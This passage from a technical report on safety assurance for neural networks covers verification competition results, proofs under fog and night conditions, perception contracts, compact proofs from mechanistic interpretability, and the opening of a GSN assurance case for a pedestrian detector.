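- If x is zero or less, ReLU(x) is 0 and ReLU(−x) is at most 1, so y is again at most 1.

The two cases cover every x, so y never exceeds 1 and the property holds. The first method's failure was therefore not evidence against it. If the limit had been 0.9, the input x = 1 would have refuted the property.

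Calculating ranges layer by layer in this way is called bound propagation. The systematic review *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* describes the general approach as computing the set of all outputs a network can produce from a given set of inputs. Some methods compute that set exactly, while faster ones compute a larger set that is certain to contain it.

Modern verifiers get tighter bounds by using straight lines instead of fixed numbers. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never exceeds (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) never exceeds (1 − x)/2. The two lines add up to 1 for every x, which proves the property without splitting. Lines work better because they preserve the fact that both parts depend on the same x.

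On larger networks, even these bounds are often too loose, and the verifier has to combine them with splitting, a method called branch and bound. If a bound does not settle the question, the verifier splits the problem by the sign of one neuron's input or by dividing the range of a network input. It then bounds each part separately, drops the parts it has proved and splits the others again.

Each neuron whose sign is undetermined can double the number of cases, so k such neurons give up to 2ᵏ cases. For the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network, that is up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In practice, one good bound can settle a huge number of cases at once, and many neurons keep the same sign throughout a small input set.

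Verification can still be slow in the worst case, however. The competition includes networks that encode 3-SAT, a logic problem of finding true or false values that satisfy a list of conditions. A method that could quickly verify every network could therefore quickly solve every 3-SAT problem, but all known methods for solving 3-SAT take exponential time on some problems. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) cites a 2021 result that deciding which outputs a network can reach is NP-complete even for the simplest networks, which puts it in the same class as 3-SAT.

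### The 2026 verification competition

The yearly competition gives the best picture of what verifiers can do. In 2026, 13 tools attempted 3,373 main-track questions, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 questions, or 94%, proving the property in 1,982 and refuting it in 1,182.

The table gives the winner's results on some of the benchmarks. These are all from the main track except cruise control, which was in a smaller second track.

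| Task | Network | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 parameters, 5 inputs | Ten rules about advice | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million parameters | Same sign after small pixel changes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Object detection (reduced YOLO) | Images of 52 × 52 pixels | Object still found after small pixel changes | 66 | 0 | 6 |
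| Indoor object recognition | 0.5–7.4 million parameters | Same object after tiny camera movements | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Photograph classification (VGG-16) | 138 million parameters | Same label after changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Photograph classification (vision transformer) | 68,000–76,000 parameters | Same label after small pixel changes | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Filtering chatbot questions | 4,000 parameters, 30 inputs | Same class for rephrased sentences | 418 | 662 | 0 |
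| Adaptive cruise control | One network | 50 rules | 34 | 16 | 0 |

The 94% doesn't estimate how often a developer could settle a question about a real product, because people who propose benchmarks choose questions that suit the time limits and often leave out the easiest ones. The chatbot filter makes up almost a third of the main track, and without it the 94% falls to 91%.

The number of parameters is also a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The winner proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, the largest network in the table, but left 77 of 200 unsettled for transformers with about 2,000 times fewer parameters. Transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU, and the difficulty also depends on which changes to the input are permitted.

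Object detection is the closest task to the pedestrian detector. The property requires at least one box to identify the same object with enough confidence after any small change to the pixels. That is a sensible requirement for braking, and the winner proved it for 66 of 72 images. But the images are tiny, and the researchers replaced the main part of the original detector with a much smaller one. No tool proved any property of the traffic sign networks, which use weights restricted to two values to save computing power. For 36 of the 45 questions, the winner found a changed image that the network classified as a different sign.

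None of the benchmarks involves a medical scan. The closest is the chatbot filter, where researchers trained one of the two networks on medical questions. They turned each sentence and many rephrasings of it into 30 numbers each, then drew the smallest box that contained all the results. The property requires the network to assign the same class to every point in the box. Tools refuted 61% of these properties, but the box also contains points that don't correspond to any actual sentence, so some of the failures could never occur.

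A proof is also only as reliable as the tool that produced it. The competition's organisers counted 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for the winner. Vibecheck, which came second, had none in the main track, although its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding agent. Other errors may have gone unnoticed, because the organisers can detect a false claim of proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. For the vision transformers, ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions, 77 more than the winner, and nobody has checked them independently.

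Rounding is another problem, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic while computers round every result. On the cruise control benchmark, which has 50 questions, the winner reported 34 proofs and two other tools each found 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one question must have received both a proof and a counterexample. The rules allow this when the counterexample violates the property only within a small rounding tolerance.

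Ladner and colleagues want every tool to eventually produce a proof that others can check. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) takes another approach by verifying the program that checks the network.

### Proofs about fog, night and low sun

Pedestrian detectors have to cope with fog and darkness more often than with a worst-case change to each pixel. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, point out that a ball around a daytime image large enough to contain a night-time version of it also contains pictures that no camera could take. A bound over such a ball therefore reveals little about how the detector performs at night.

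They therefore used a line instead of a ball for networks that steer a simulated car from camera images. At many positions along a road, they rendered the view in clear weather and again in fog, at night or in low sun. They then blended the two images:

x(s) = x_clear + s(x_condition − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1

This leaves the verifier with one unknown, the strength s, instead of thousands of pixels.

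The researchers also derived the steering limit from the lane. The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164 metres, which leaves 0.668 metres on each side. At speed v, with a distance L between the axles, a steering error Δδ that lasts T seconds moves the car sideways by about

y = v²T²Δδ / 2L

The car drives at 8.94 metres per second (20 mph), L is 3.005 metres, and the researchers set T to 1.85 seconds. With these values, a steering error of about 0.84 degrees uses up the whole margin. A network passes if the change in conditions cannot shift its steering by more than that angle on average over the lap, even if s differs from one position to the next.

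To get tight enough bounds, they divided the range of s into 16 parts and bounded each separately. With only four parts, one bound came out 7% above the limit. The calculation for one condition took a few minutes on one graphics processor. On a city road with 133 positions, the calculation covers more combinations of strengths than anyone could test by driving.

Ghalan and colleagues verified four networks, with between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU neurons. Two drove on a motorway and two on the city road, and one network in each pair was trained only on clear weather. For comparison, they also drove the networks in the simulator in full fog, full darkness and low sun. The verifier's result matched the driving result in 10 of the 12 cases. In the other two, the car stayed in its lane but the verifier found a pattern of changing strengths that would exceed the limit. The six motorway matches are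 weaker evidence because the researchers had chosen T from the steering errors at which cars left the lane on that road.

Two of the matches on the city road also show a problem with the property. The network trained only in clear weather left its lane in full fog, although its average steering error there was 0.69 times the limit. The average exceeded the limit only in a blend with 41% fog, where it was 1.01 times the limit. In low sun, the average error was 0.37 times the limit at full strength and 1.87 times at 60%. Ghalan and colleagues conclude that checking only full strength would have cleared a network that fails between the test cases. But the cars left the lane at full strength, where the calculation found no violation. Averaging may be the reason, because an error to the left on one bend cancels an error to the right on another, although either could take the car out of its lane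 within two seconds.

The limit also ignores mistakes that a network already makes in clear weather. On the city road, one network strayed by up to 0.40 metres in clear weather and up to 0.67 metres, the entire margin, in low sun. The verifier still certified the network for low sun because it measured only how far the steering differed from the clear-weather steering.

These flaws are in the property and can be corrected, for example by averaging over two seconds instead of a whole lap. Knowing whether the blended images are realistic is harder. Thinning real fog changes the view of near and distant objects by different proportions, so a blend only approximates thinner fog. The researchers had first tried a standard fog formula, which reproduced the simulator's images fairly well, but the network reacted to it far more strongly than to the simulator's fog.

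Camera movement is another change that matters on the road. In the competition's indoor benchmark, the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre, far less than a loose mount would allow. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) extends proofs to three-dimensional camera movement, but only for mostly flat scenes such as road markings and traffic signs. Pedestrians are not flat, so this method does not yet cover the detector.

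### Proofs about medical images

In medical imaging, the counterpart of fog is a change of scanner or scanner settings. Researchers mostly test how software handles such changes rather than prove properties about it. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) describes a typical experiment with software that outlines brain tumours. The researchers altered 271 scans by adding noise, uneven brightness or blur, or by changing the contrast, which gave 12 settings including the original scans. They call the experiment a controlled substitute for a change of scanner, not a replacement for tests on patients from elsewhere.

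Such an experiment doesn't show what happens between the settings it tests. The blending method could help, and for some changes it would be more exact than it is for fog. For example, if uneven brightness has a fixed pattern, its effect on each pixel is proportional to its strength, so the blended images exactly match those at intermediate strengths. However, networks that process three-dimensional scans are usually much larger than the steering networks, which makes the method harder to apply.

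*Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (2022) reports proofs about networks that analyze medical images, including chest X-rays of patients with and without pneumonia. The proofs concern a network's explanation, meaning the pixels its answer depends on most. One guarantee was that no change of up to 2.5% in the network's weights could manipulate that explanation. The researchers obtained useful guarantees only for networks trained with the paper's own method. A pneumonia network trained in the ordinary way resisted the attacks they tried, but they could not prove that no attack would succeed.

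Each X-ray had 784 pixels, whereas a mammogram has millions. A stable explanation also does not show that the diagnosis is correct. Proofs about medical images are therefore much less advanced than those about driving, and none of this work would let the maker of mammogram-reading software certify that it will stay reliable after a change of X-ray machine.

### Perception contracts and closed-loop proofs

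A perception contract is a property that limits how far a network's estimate may be from the truth. Suppose the contract for the pedestrian detector is that its estimate of the distance to a pedestrian is always within 2 metres of the true distance. An engineer can then work out when a car travelling at 50 km/h has to brake, without analysing the network again:

- The car needs 13.8 metres to stop and travels 4.2 metres before the brakes act, which makes 18.0 metres.
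- The camera takes ten images a second, so the car covers up to 1.4 metres between one estimate and the next.
- The estimate may be 2 metres too long.

These add up to 21.4 metres. If the software brakes as soon as the estimate is 22 metres or less, the car stops just before it reaches a stationary pedestrian on a dry road.

This is a simple closed-loop proof. It covers the vehicle together with the network, whose output affects what the camera captures next. Rueß and Burton write the general form for emergency braking as

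EB(S) ⊆ S

Here S is a set of situations known to be safe, and the braking system EB must take the car from any situation in S to another situation in S. In the example, S would contain the situations in which the car can still stop in time. The safe distance defined in RSS could give a similar set for following another car.

The contract is harder to prove than the physics, because an engineer would need to define the set of all images that show a pedestrian at a given distance. This is the specification gap again. One workaround is to replace the camera with a second network that generates images. A competition benchmark does this for a car following another vehicle. Its inputs are the true distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and each property requires the estimated distance to stay close to the true one. The winner proved eight of these properties, refuted 12 and left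 one unsettled. The eight proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, and a real camera will capture others.

In a related benchmark, an aircraft steers along a taxiway by camera, again with generated images. The property requires the network's steering to stay within a set margin of a simple linear formula. The winner proved 59 of 60 cases. Engineers can then analyse the aircraft's movement using the formula and the margin instead of the network.

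One contract may not suit all conditions. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) found that TaxiNet, a network made by Boeing for the same task, performs very differently in bright and dark conditions. A single error limit would have to be loose enough for the dark, which could make it impossible to prove that the aircraft stays near the centre line even in daylight. The researchers therefore analyse each set of conditions as a separate scenario and then combine the results.

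Other closed-loop proofs leave out the camera. One benchmark tests whether a controller keeps a system safe whichever permitted state it starts in, and the network that the tools verify also models how the system moves. The winning tool proved the property in six of the 12 cases and disproved it in the other six. But each system has only two to six variables, such as position and speed. Complete proofs are therefore possible where a few numbers describe the situation, but much harder where the system has to extract those numbers from an image.

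### Does a proof show that the system is safe?

The main objection to this work is that a system can provably satisfy the written property without meeting the safety goal behind it. A detector that never reports a pedestrian, for instance, gives the same answer for every image, so it satisfies a property that only requires the answer to stay unchanged, for any ε. Requiring the correct label rules out this detector, but only at images that people have labelled. Rueß and Burton use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they specify. A proof does not close this gap, as in the case of the certified steering network that used up its whole lane margin.

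Proving that a network satisfies several properties also does not guarantee that it satisfies another. The 2026 competition added 50 monotonicity properties for the ACAS Xu networks. Such properties generally require an output to move in only one direction as an input rises. Four tools refuted all 50. The violations may not be dangerous, but the ten standard properties had not ruled them out.

Defenders of formal proofs can argue that proving even a partial property rules out a specific failure, which is convincing when the property comes from a hazard analysis. A proof that the sepsis model never changes the dose by more than 0.75 would rule out larger changes for every patient within the stated ranges, including those with combinations of measurements that no hospital has recorded. A dose check outside the model would also prevent larger changes, but the proof would show in advance that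 the check would never be triggered.

The reply is weaker for local robustness. Suppose a verifier proves that pixel changes below a set size cannot make the detector miss any of the pedestrians in 30,000 test images. Camera noise below that size then cannot cause a miss in those images. But the proof does not show that the detector will see other pedestrians whose clothes blend into the background, and testers need as many encounters as before to measure how often it misses them. Local robustness would matter more if small pixel changes were shown to cause a substantial share of missed pedestrians, but none of the studies described here shows this.

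Refutations avoid part of the objection. A developer can run a counterexample through the network and see the wrong answer without trusting the verifier. A realistic counterexample reveals a fault even if the property was incomplete. For networks still in development, a refutation may be more useful than a proof.

A proof also applies only to one trained network and does not carry over when the developer retrains it. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that certified robustness varies greatly between networks that differ only in the random numbers used in training. Developers would therefore have to repeat the proof for every update, which is practical if it takes minutes. Proofs are not yet possible for the largest models, and Ladner and Althoff acknowledge in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) that verifiers do not yet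 scale to a whole language model. Some researchers are trying to make proofs easier by using a network's internal structure.

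## Proofs and tests based on a model's internal mechanisms

A verifier calculates with a network's weights and does not require an explanation of what any part of the network does. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for such explanations by studying which internal computations produce a network's behaviour. Their findings could support a safety claim by making a proof shorter or by giving engineers a reason to expect good test results to continue on untested inputs.

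Suppose two pedestrian detectors each find 99% of the pedestrians in a test set, and nearly all the test images show people at crossings. One detector responds to the shape of a person, while the other relies partly on the crossing's painted stripes, because most pedestrians in its training images stood near them. The test scores don't show this difference. But if engineers can determine which computation each detector uses, they can predict that the second will miss more people who cross elsewhere, before collecting images of them.

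That prediction assumes that the network works the same way on the new images. Even the first detector might use different parts of its network for a person in a wheelchair. Evidence about a mechanism therefore has to cover both what the mechanism does and when it operates. Some researchers use "mechanistic verification" to mean supporting a claim about behaviour with a proof or causal test of the computation behind it, but the term has no standard definition.

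### Features, circuits, probes and interventions

A feature is a pattern of activity inside a network that corresponds to something recognisable, such as a wheel. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes an early study which found that an image classifier's first layers detected edges and its deeper layers responded to more complex patterns.

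A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out a task. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) describes a circuit that earlier researchers had reported in a small network that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. The network represents each number with sines and cosines, combines them using the standard formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum, and picks the answer that best matches the result.

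A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from a network's internal activity, such as whether an image shows a night scene. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers change the internal activity and observe the output, which is called a causal intervention. In a pedestrian detector, for example, they could replace the activity that represents the stripes of a crossing with activity from an image without stripes. If the detector then misses a pedestrian it had detected before, it was relying on the stripes.

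### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

The most direct way to prove how accurate a network is is to run it on every possible input, which is feasible only for tiny tasks. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether an explanation of the network could replace most of that work. They trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and report the largest. This task has 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs, so they could still check every one for comparison. On average, the networks answered 99.92% correctly.

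The networks all use much the same method. They give more weight to larger numbers and then copy the number with the most weight to the output. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so for the input 12, 40, 7, 38, the 40 gets about 12 times as much weight as the 38. Inputs such as 39, 39, 39, 40 are harder because the three smaller numbers together have almost as much weight as the largest (3 compared with 3.4).

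This explanation shortens the proof in three ways:

1. Because the network computes a weighted average, its answer on an input with two different smaller numbers must be right if its answers are right when either of those numbers fills both places. The proof therefore needs to consider only three numbers at a time: the largest, the last in the list, which has a separate effect on the calculation, and one other.
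2. Because the weight depends almost entirely on a number's size, the proof can group together all the numbers well below the largest and check only the worst case. If the worst case fails, the whole group counts as wrong.
3. For the parts of the network that the explanation leaves out, the proof assumes whatever values would do the most damage.

The third step keeps the proof valid even though the explanation simplifies the network, so a poor explanation weakens the guarantee but never makes it false.

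Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and ran them on all 151 networks. The table gives average results for four of them.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Consider three numbers at a time | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the smaller numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |

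The first shortcut makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The next makes it only another 16 times shorter and lowers the guarantee by another 25 points. The networks' actual accuracy is 99.92%, so nearly all of that loss comes from the proof and not from the networks' errors.

The last two rows show that careful reasoning can recover some of the loss. The cruder version finds the worst case for two parts of the calculation separately, even though both depend on the same number, so it has the same weakness as simple bound propagation. The better version first moves most of the shared effect into one of the two parts, which doubles the guarantee with about the same amount of computation.

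The researchers also estimated how many values each proof leaves unexplained. Running every input leaves about a billion and the three-number proof leaves 16,000, and shorter proofs generally left fewer. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. Both results support the idea that understanding makes proofs shorter, at least for this task. They also tested their method on 604 more networks trained on lists of other lengths.

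### Why small errors become large ones

The shortest proofs failed because of small deviations from the explanation that follow no known pattern, which Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. The problem appears in the part of the network that sets the weights, which is the product of several tables of numbers. The strongest pattern in this product, "larger numbers get more weight", is about 620 times stronger than the next one, so ignoring everything else causes little error.

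However, calculating the whole product takes a lot of computation, and simplifying each table before multiplying would shorten the proof. Each simplification introduces a small error, and the bound has to cover the worst possible combination of errors. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, too large to guarantee anything useful. To illustrate, a hundred errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to a total of about 10 in size, but a bound that holds for any combination of signs must be at least 100.

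Errors can build up at more steps in a deeper network. The researchers suspect that in many cases no short explanation exists for why the errors cancel in practice, so they suggest settling for arguments about what typically happens instead of the worst case. That may be a sensible way to study networks, but it would give up the main safety advantage of a proof, which is that it also covers the unlucky cases.

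The guarantees are also much weaker than what might be needed for safety. The pedestrian detector in the earlier example is allowed to miss one person in 10,000, so it must detect 99.99% of the people it encounters. The three-number proof guarantees only 95.3% accuracy, on a task that a programmer could solve in one line of code. Compact proofs also need an exact statement of which inputs can occur, how often, and what the right answer is for each. Such a statement is easy to write for lists of numbers but not for street scenes, so a better explanation of the detector would not remove the specification gap.

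### Later compact proofs

Two later studies extended the method to harder tasks. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects and report the resulting rearrangement. Two earlier groups had published different explanations of how such networks work. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from proofs based on those explanations alone. Their own explanation led to a proof that ran three times faster than checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained.

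A threefold saving matters little when there are only 14,400 inputs. More usefully, the proofs exposed gaps in explanations that had seemed plausible. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) likewise presents compact proofs as a way to judge explanations obtained by other methods. Such proofs could be valuable in an assurance case even if their guarantees are too weak to use, because a reviewer could use them to test whether the developer's account of the network is complete.

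The other study dealt with layers of ReLU neurons, which the networks of Gross and colleagues did not have. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, examined networks that add two numbers, a and b, and give the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers had described what goes into the ReLU layer and what comes out, but not how the layer produces it. Yip and colleagues found that the neurons approximate an integral:

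∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)), with φ from −π to π

Here c is a possible answer and k is one of a few frequencies that the network uses. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each neuron contributes the area of one thin rectangle under the curve, and together these areas approximate an integral.

This explanation let the researchers prove an upper limit on the layer's error without running any inputs through it, in time proportional to the number of neurons. In their main example, they proved that the error is at most 48% to 70% of the size of the integral, depending on the frequency. The actual error is only 3% to 5%. They attribute the gap to not fully understanding how the rectangles' errors cancel, so this proof is loose for a similar reason to the earlier ones.

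### Circuits with provable guarantees

Compact proofs require researchers to work out an explanation by hand. Hadad and colleagues automate the more limited task of finding a small circuit that gives nearly the same output as the whole network. The usual methods compare the two on a sample of inputs, so a circuit may match the network on every sampled image but differ after a tiny change to one of them.

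They define two guarantees, each with a permitted difference δ:

- Input robustness: the outputs of the circuit and the network differ by at most δ for every image within a set distance of the chosen images, when the parts outside the circuit have fixed values.
- Patching robustness: the outputs differ by at most δ on the chosen images, whatever values the parts outside the circuit take, provided that some image in a given set could produce those values.

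The second guarantee addresses a common criticism of circuit research. To isolate a circuit, researchers usually set everything else to zero or to its average value, but the network may never produce such values in use. A circuit that works only under those settings may be an artifact of the method.

The basic algorithm starts with the whole network and removes one part at a time. After each removal, a verifier compares the remaining circuit with the original by treating them as a single larger network and bounding the difference between their outputs. The algorithm leaves the part out if the guarantee still holds and puts it back otherwise.

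The result may still contain unnecessary parts. Suppose one part adds 5 to the output and another subtracts 5. Removing either one changes the output, so the algorithm keeps both, even though removing both would change nothing. Hadad and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if adding parts to a valid circuit never makes it invalid. They also show that combining the two guarantees can ensure this condition holds, given certain requirements on the sets of inputs and internal values.

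They tested the method on four kinds of images, with 100 circuits for each. The parts were single neurons in the digit network and filters, which are groups of neurons that look for the same pattern across an image, in the others. These are the results for input robustness:

| Images | Sampled circuits that met the guarantee | Average parts, sampled | Average parts, proved | Average time per proved circuit |
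|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| German traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The new algorithm accepts only circuits that the verifier has approved, so all of its circuits meet the guarantee. The sampled circuits were almost as small and took less than a second to find, but they often failed, which is the more informative result. The results for patching robustness were similar, with only 33% to 63% of the circuits from the usual methods meeting the guarantee. Anyone who cites a circuit as evidence of safety should therefore say how they checked it beyond the sample.

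The guarantee establishes that the circuit matches the network, but the network itself can still be wrong. If a detector misses a child in a dark coat, a faithful circuit will miss the child too. Like local robustness, the guarantee applies only near the chosen images, and a different set of images may need a different circuit. The method also does not explain what the circuit computes. An engineer still has to investigate whether it responds to people or to stripes, although this is easier with only seven filters to examine.

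Finding the circuit doesn't reduce the computation needed for verification either, because the verifier has to analyse the full network as well as the circuit. The method therefore doesn't yet work on networks that are too large for a verifier, whereas compact proofs aim to reduce the computation needed.

### Properties that refer to wheels and ears

Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, try to get around the specification gap by writing properties about a network's internal concepts instead of pixels. One of their examples is

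if the output is "truck", then wheels > ears

which means that the network's internal activity must match "wheels" more closely than "ears". A classifier that called something a truck while representing ears more strongly than wheels would probably be right by accident, if it was right at all.

The classifier has no labelled place for wheels, so the researchers borrow the concepts from CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. CLIP converts both pictures and text into lists of 512 numbers, and lists for matching pictures and captions point in similar directions. The check works as follows:

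1. Average CLIP's lists for several captions about wheels, such as "a photo of wheels", to get a direction for the concept.
2. Learn a linear formula that converts the classifier's internal activity for an image into CLIP's list for the same image.
3. Compare the converted activity with the directions for wheels and ears. The property holds for an image if "wheels" is closer.

The researchers applied this to ResNet18, a standard image classifier, using ten classes and 18 concepts. They split the network into an encoder, which turns pixels into 512 internal numbers, and a final layer, which turns those numbers into a class. The proof covers only the final layer. Because that layer and the conversion formula are both linear, a solver could check each property in seconds.

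The results were modest. The researchers first had the solver search a box of internal activity, bounded by the range of each of the 512 numbers across all images the network classifies as trucks. This box also contains many combinations of values that no image produces, and the researchers found that these often caused the violations. They then grouped images that activate similar neurons and drew a smaller box around each group. The violations became smaller, but two of the 11 boxes for trucks satisfied every property only because each contained a single point. Mangal and colleagues conclude that the properties hold only in small regions and compare them with local robustness.

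The direction of the property also matters for safety. The property "if the output is 'pedestrian', the features of a person are present" would guard against false alarms. To prevent missed pedestrians, engineers need the reverse, "if the features of a person are present, the output is 'pedestrian'". The researchers' notation can express both kinds, and one of their examples of the second requires the model to classify an image with metal and wheels but no ears as a truck or a car. However, they report results only for the first kind.

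Even the reverse property would not cover a pedestrian whom the encoder fails to represent. If someone's clothes blend into the background and no "person" features appear, the condition is false, so the network satisfies the property while missing the person. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath et al., 2025), a later study of the same type of network, attributed about 40% of ordinary misclassifications to the encoder and 60% to the final layer. For images altered to fool the network, it attributed 90% of misclassifications to the encoder.

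Hu and colleagues also use the concepts to monitor the network while it runs. They compare the concepts for a new image with the typical patterns for right and wrong answers, and flag the image if its concepts are closer to the pattern for wrong answers. This detected errors with about 80% accuracy. If that figure applied equally to right and wrong answers, and the classifier was right 97% of the time, the monitor would flag 24 of the 30 errors in every 1,000 images but also 194 correct answers. Only about one flag in nine would mark an actual error, which is probably too few for a car that slows down at every flag.

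### Whether the features belong to the model

The concepts in these properties are read from CLIP, not directly from the classifier. Research on large language models relies on similar stand-ins. Single neurons in these models often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network to represent the same activity with a few active features, which they can label. A sparse autoencoder reproduces the activity at one point in the model, while a transcoder reproduces what one layer calculates.

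Ladner and Althoff object that the labels then describe the stand-in, and apply to the model only as far as the two match. Researchers usually check the match on ordinary text. The two authors instead ask whether it holds for every internal state in a set H, which they build from paraphrases of a sentence. A stand-in passes with tolerance δ if, for every h in H,

‖h − SAE(h)‖∞ ≤ δ for a sparse autoencoder, or ‖MLP(h) − TC(h)‖∞ ≤ δ for a transcoder

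In other words, each number the stand-in produces must be within δ of the model's. MLP is the layer that the transcoder TC replaces.

They first showed that the features themselves are unstable. For five language models, they searched each set of states for the one that changed the 20 strongest features most. When the set came from replacing one word with a synonym, typically only about 8 to 16 of the 20 features remained in the worst layer, depending on the model and type of stand-in. When the set came from another language model rephrasing the whole sentence, about 2 to 11 remained.

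They then used a verifier to bound the mismatch. They proved that in an early layer of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the autoencoder typically stays within 1 of the true activity, which is about the size of the changes that paraphrasing causes. The mismatch grew in later layers, and they argue that it became too large for meaningful interpretation. Their search also found actual states with large mismatches, so the growth was not just due to loose proofs.

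The proposed remedy is to train the stand-in to account for the whole set instead of single examples. For one GPT-2 layer, this cut the proven limit on the mismatch by about 90%, but it also reduced accuracy on the original sentences. Even so, the proof guaranteed survival for only two or three of the 20 strongest features.

Several assumptions limit the critique. The sets are boxes drawn around the states that real paraphrases produce, so they also contain states that may not match any sentence. In the paper's main example, "somebody" replaces "someone" in a request about culturing a laboratory sample, and the features related to biology disappear. But that state came from a search of the box, so the example does not show that the new word alone would hide those features from a safety reviewer.

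A change of features may also be correct, because GPT-2 itself predicted a different next word after 21% of the smallest paraphrases, and an accurate stand-in should reflect that. The authors acknowledge this and attribute part of the instability to GPT-2.

The title, *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, is broader than the result. This objection applies to the concept properties, because the formula that links ResNet18 to CLIP accounts for only about 79% of the variation in CLIP's numbers, so a proof about "wheels" is partly a proof about the formula. It does not apply to compact proofs or the circuits of Hadad and colleagues, which use the network's own weights.

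There are other reasons to be careful with stand-ins. Ladner and Althoff cite one study in which autoencoders trained on the same model and data learned different features. In another, an automatic test of autoencoders' labels gave about the same scores for models with random weights as for trained models. A developer who wants to use a labelled feature as safety evidence should at least show that changing the feature changes the model's output in the way its label implies, and that the stand-in matches the model under the device's operating conditions.

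### How large the models are

The four lines of research have been applied to models of very different sizes. The proofs for the largest models cover only part of each model, so the parameter counts overstate how much has been proved. Some of the counts below are calculated from the models' published dimensions.

| Research | Largest model | What the proofs cover |
|---|---|---|
| Compact proofs | About 8,000 parameters for the largest of four numbers; about 200,000 for addition | Every possible input, but only part of the addition network |
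| Provable circuits | Small image classifiers of the kind used in verification competitions | The whole network, near chosen images |
| Concept properties | ResNet18, about 11 million parameters | The final layer, about 5,000 parameters, in small regions |
| Checks on stand-ins | Language models with up to 2.6 billion parameters | One stand-in at a time, near paraphrases of one sentence |

For a sparse autoencoder, the last kind of proof uses only a range of activity recorded from the language model, not the model's weights, and tests how well the autoencoder copies that activity. The transcoder proofs include part of the model, but in GPT-2 that part is a single layer with about 4.7 million parameters. The goal is to link such proofs from layer to layer until they cover a whole model. For the GPT-2 layer examined most closely, the sets the proofs can handle are still about five times too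 small.

Companies seldom publish the size of the networks in their cars or mammogram readers, so an openly available detector serves as a rough guide here. Versions of YOLOv5, the network in the simulated car that braked too late for children, have between about 2 million and 87 million parameters. Even the smallest has roughly ten times as many parameters as the largest network with a compact proof, and it processes photographs instead of pairs of numbers. Verifiers can check some narrow properties of networks this size, as they did for VGG-16, but they don't explain how the network works.

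None of these experiments involved a pedestrian detector or a medical device. A more realistic first target may be a small clinical model that works from measurements, such as the one that recommends doses for sepsis. Engineers can already write its main requirement as a formula, so researchers could focus on explaining how the network works.

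## Building the assurance case and judging how much to trust it

After engineers combine test results, proofs and explanations of a network's internal workings into an assurance case, reviewers decide whether the whole argument holds. Their decision should depend on how clearly the engineers present the argument, and even more on how hard anyone has tried to find fault with it.

### Two notations

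Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) shows an assurance case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. Its name for a claim is a "goal", and its name for an item of evidence is a "solution". A small case for the pedestrian detector, using the figures derived earlier for a car at 50 km/h, could look like this:

- Goal 1: In all but one in 10,000 encounters, the detector reports a pedestrian in the car's path early enough for the car to stop.
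- Context: Dry city streets in daylight, at up to 50 km/h.
- Assumption: The brakes act within 0.3 seconds and slow the car at 7 metres per second squared.
- Strategy: Argue separately about how early a report has to come and how often the detector achieves this.
- Justification: The detector can fail only by reporting a pedestrian late or not at all.
- Goal 2: A report within half a second of the pedestrian being 25 metres away leaves room to stop. Solution: a stopping-distance calculation and braking tests.
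- Goal 3: The detector gives that report in all but one in 10,000 encounters. Solution: 30,000 varied test encounters without a miss.

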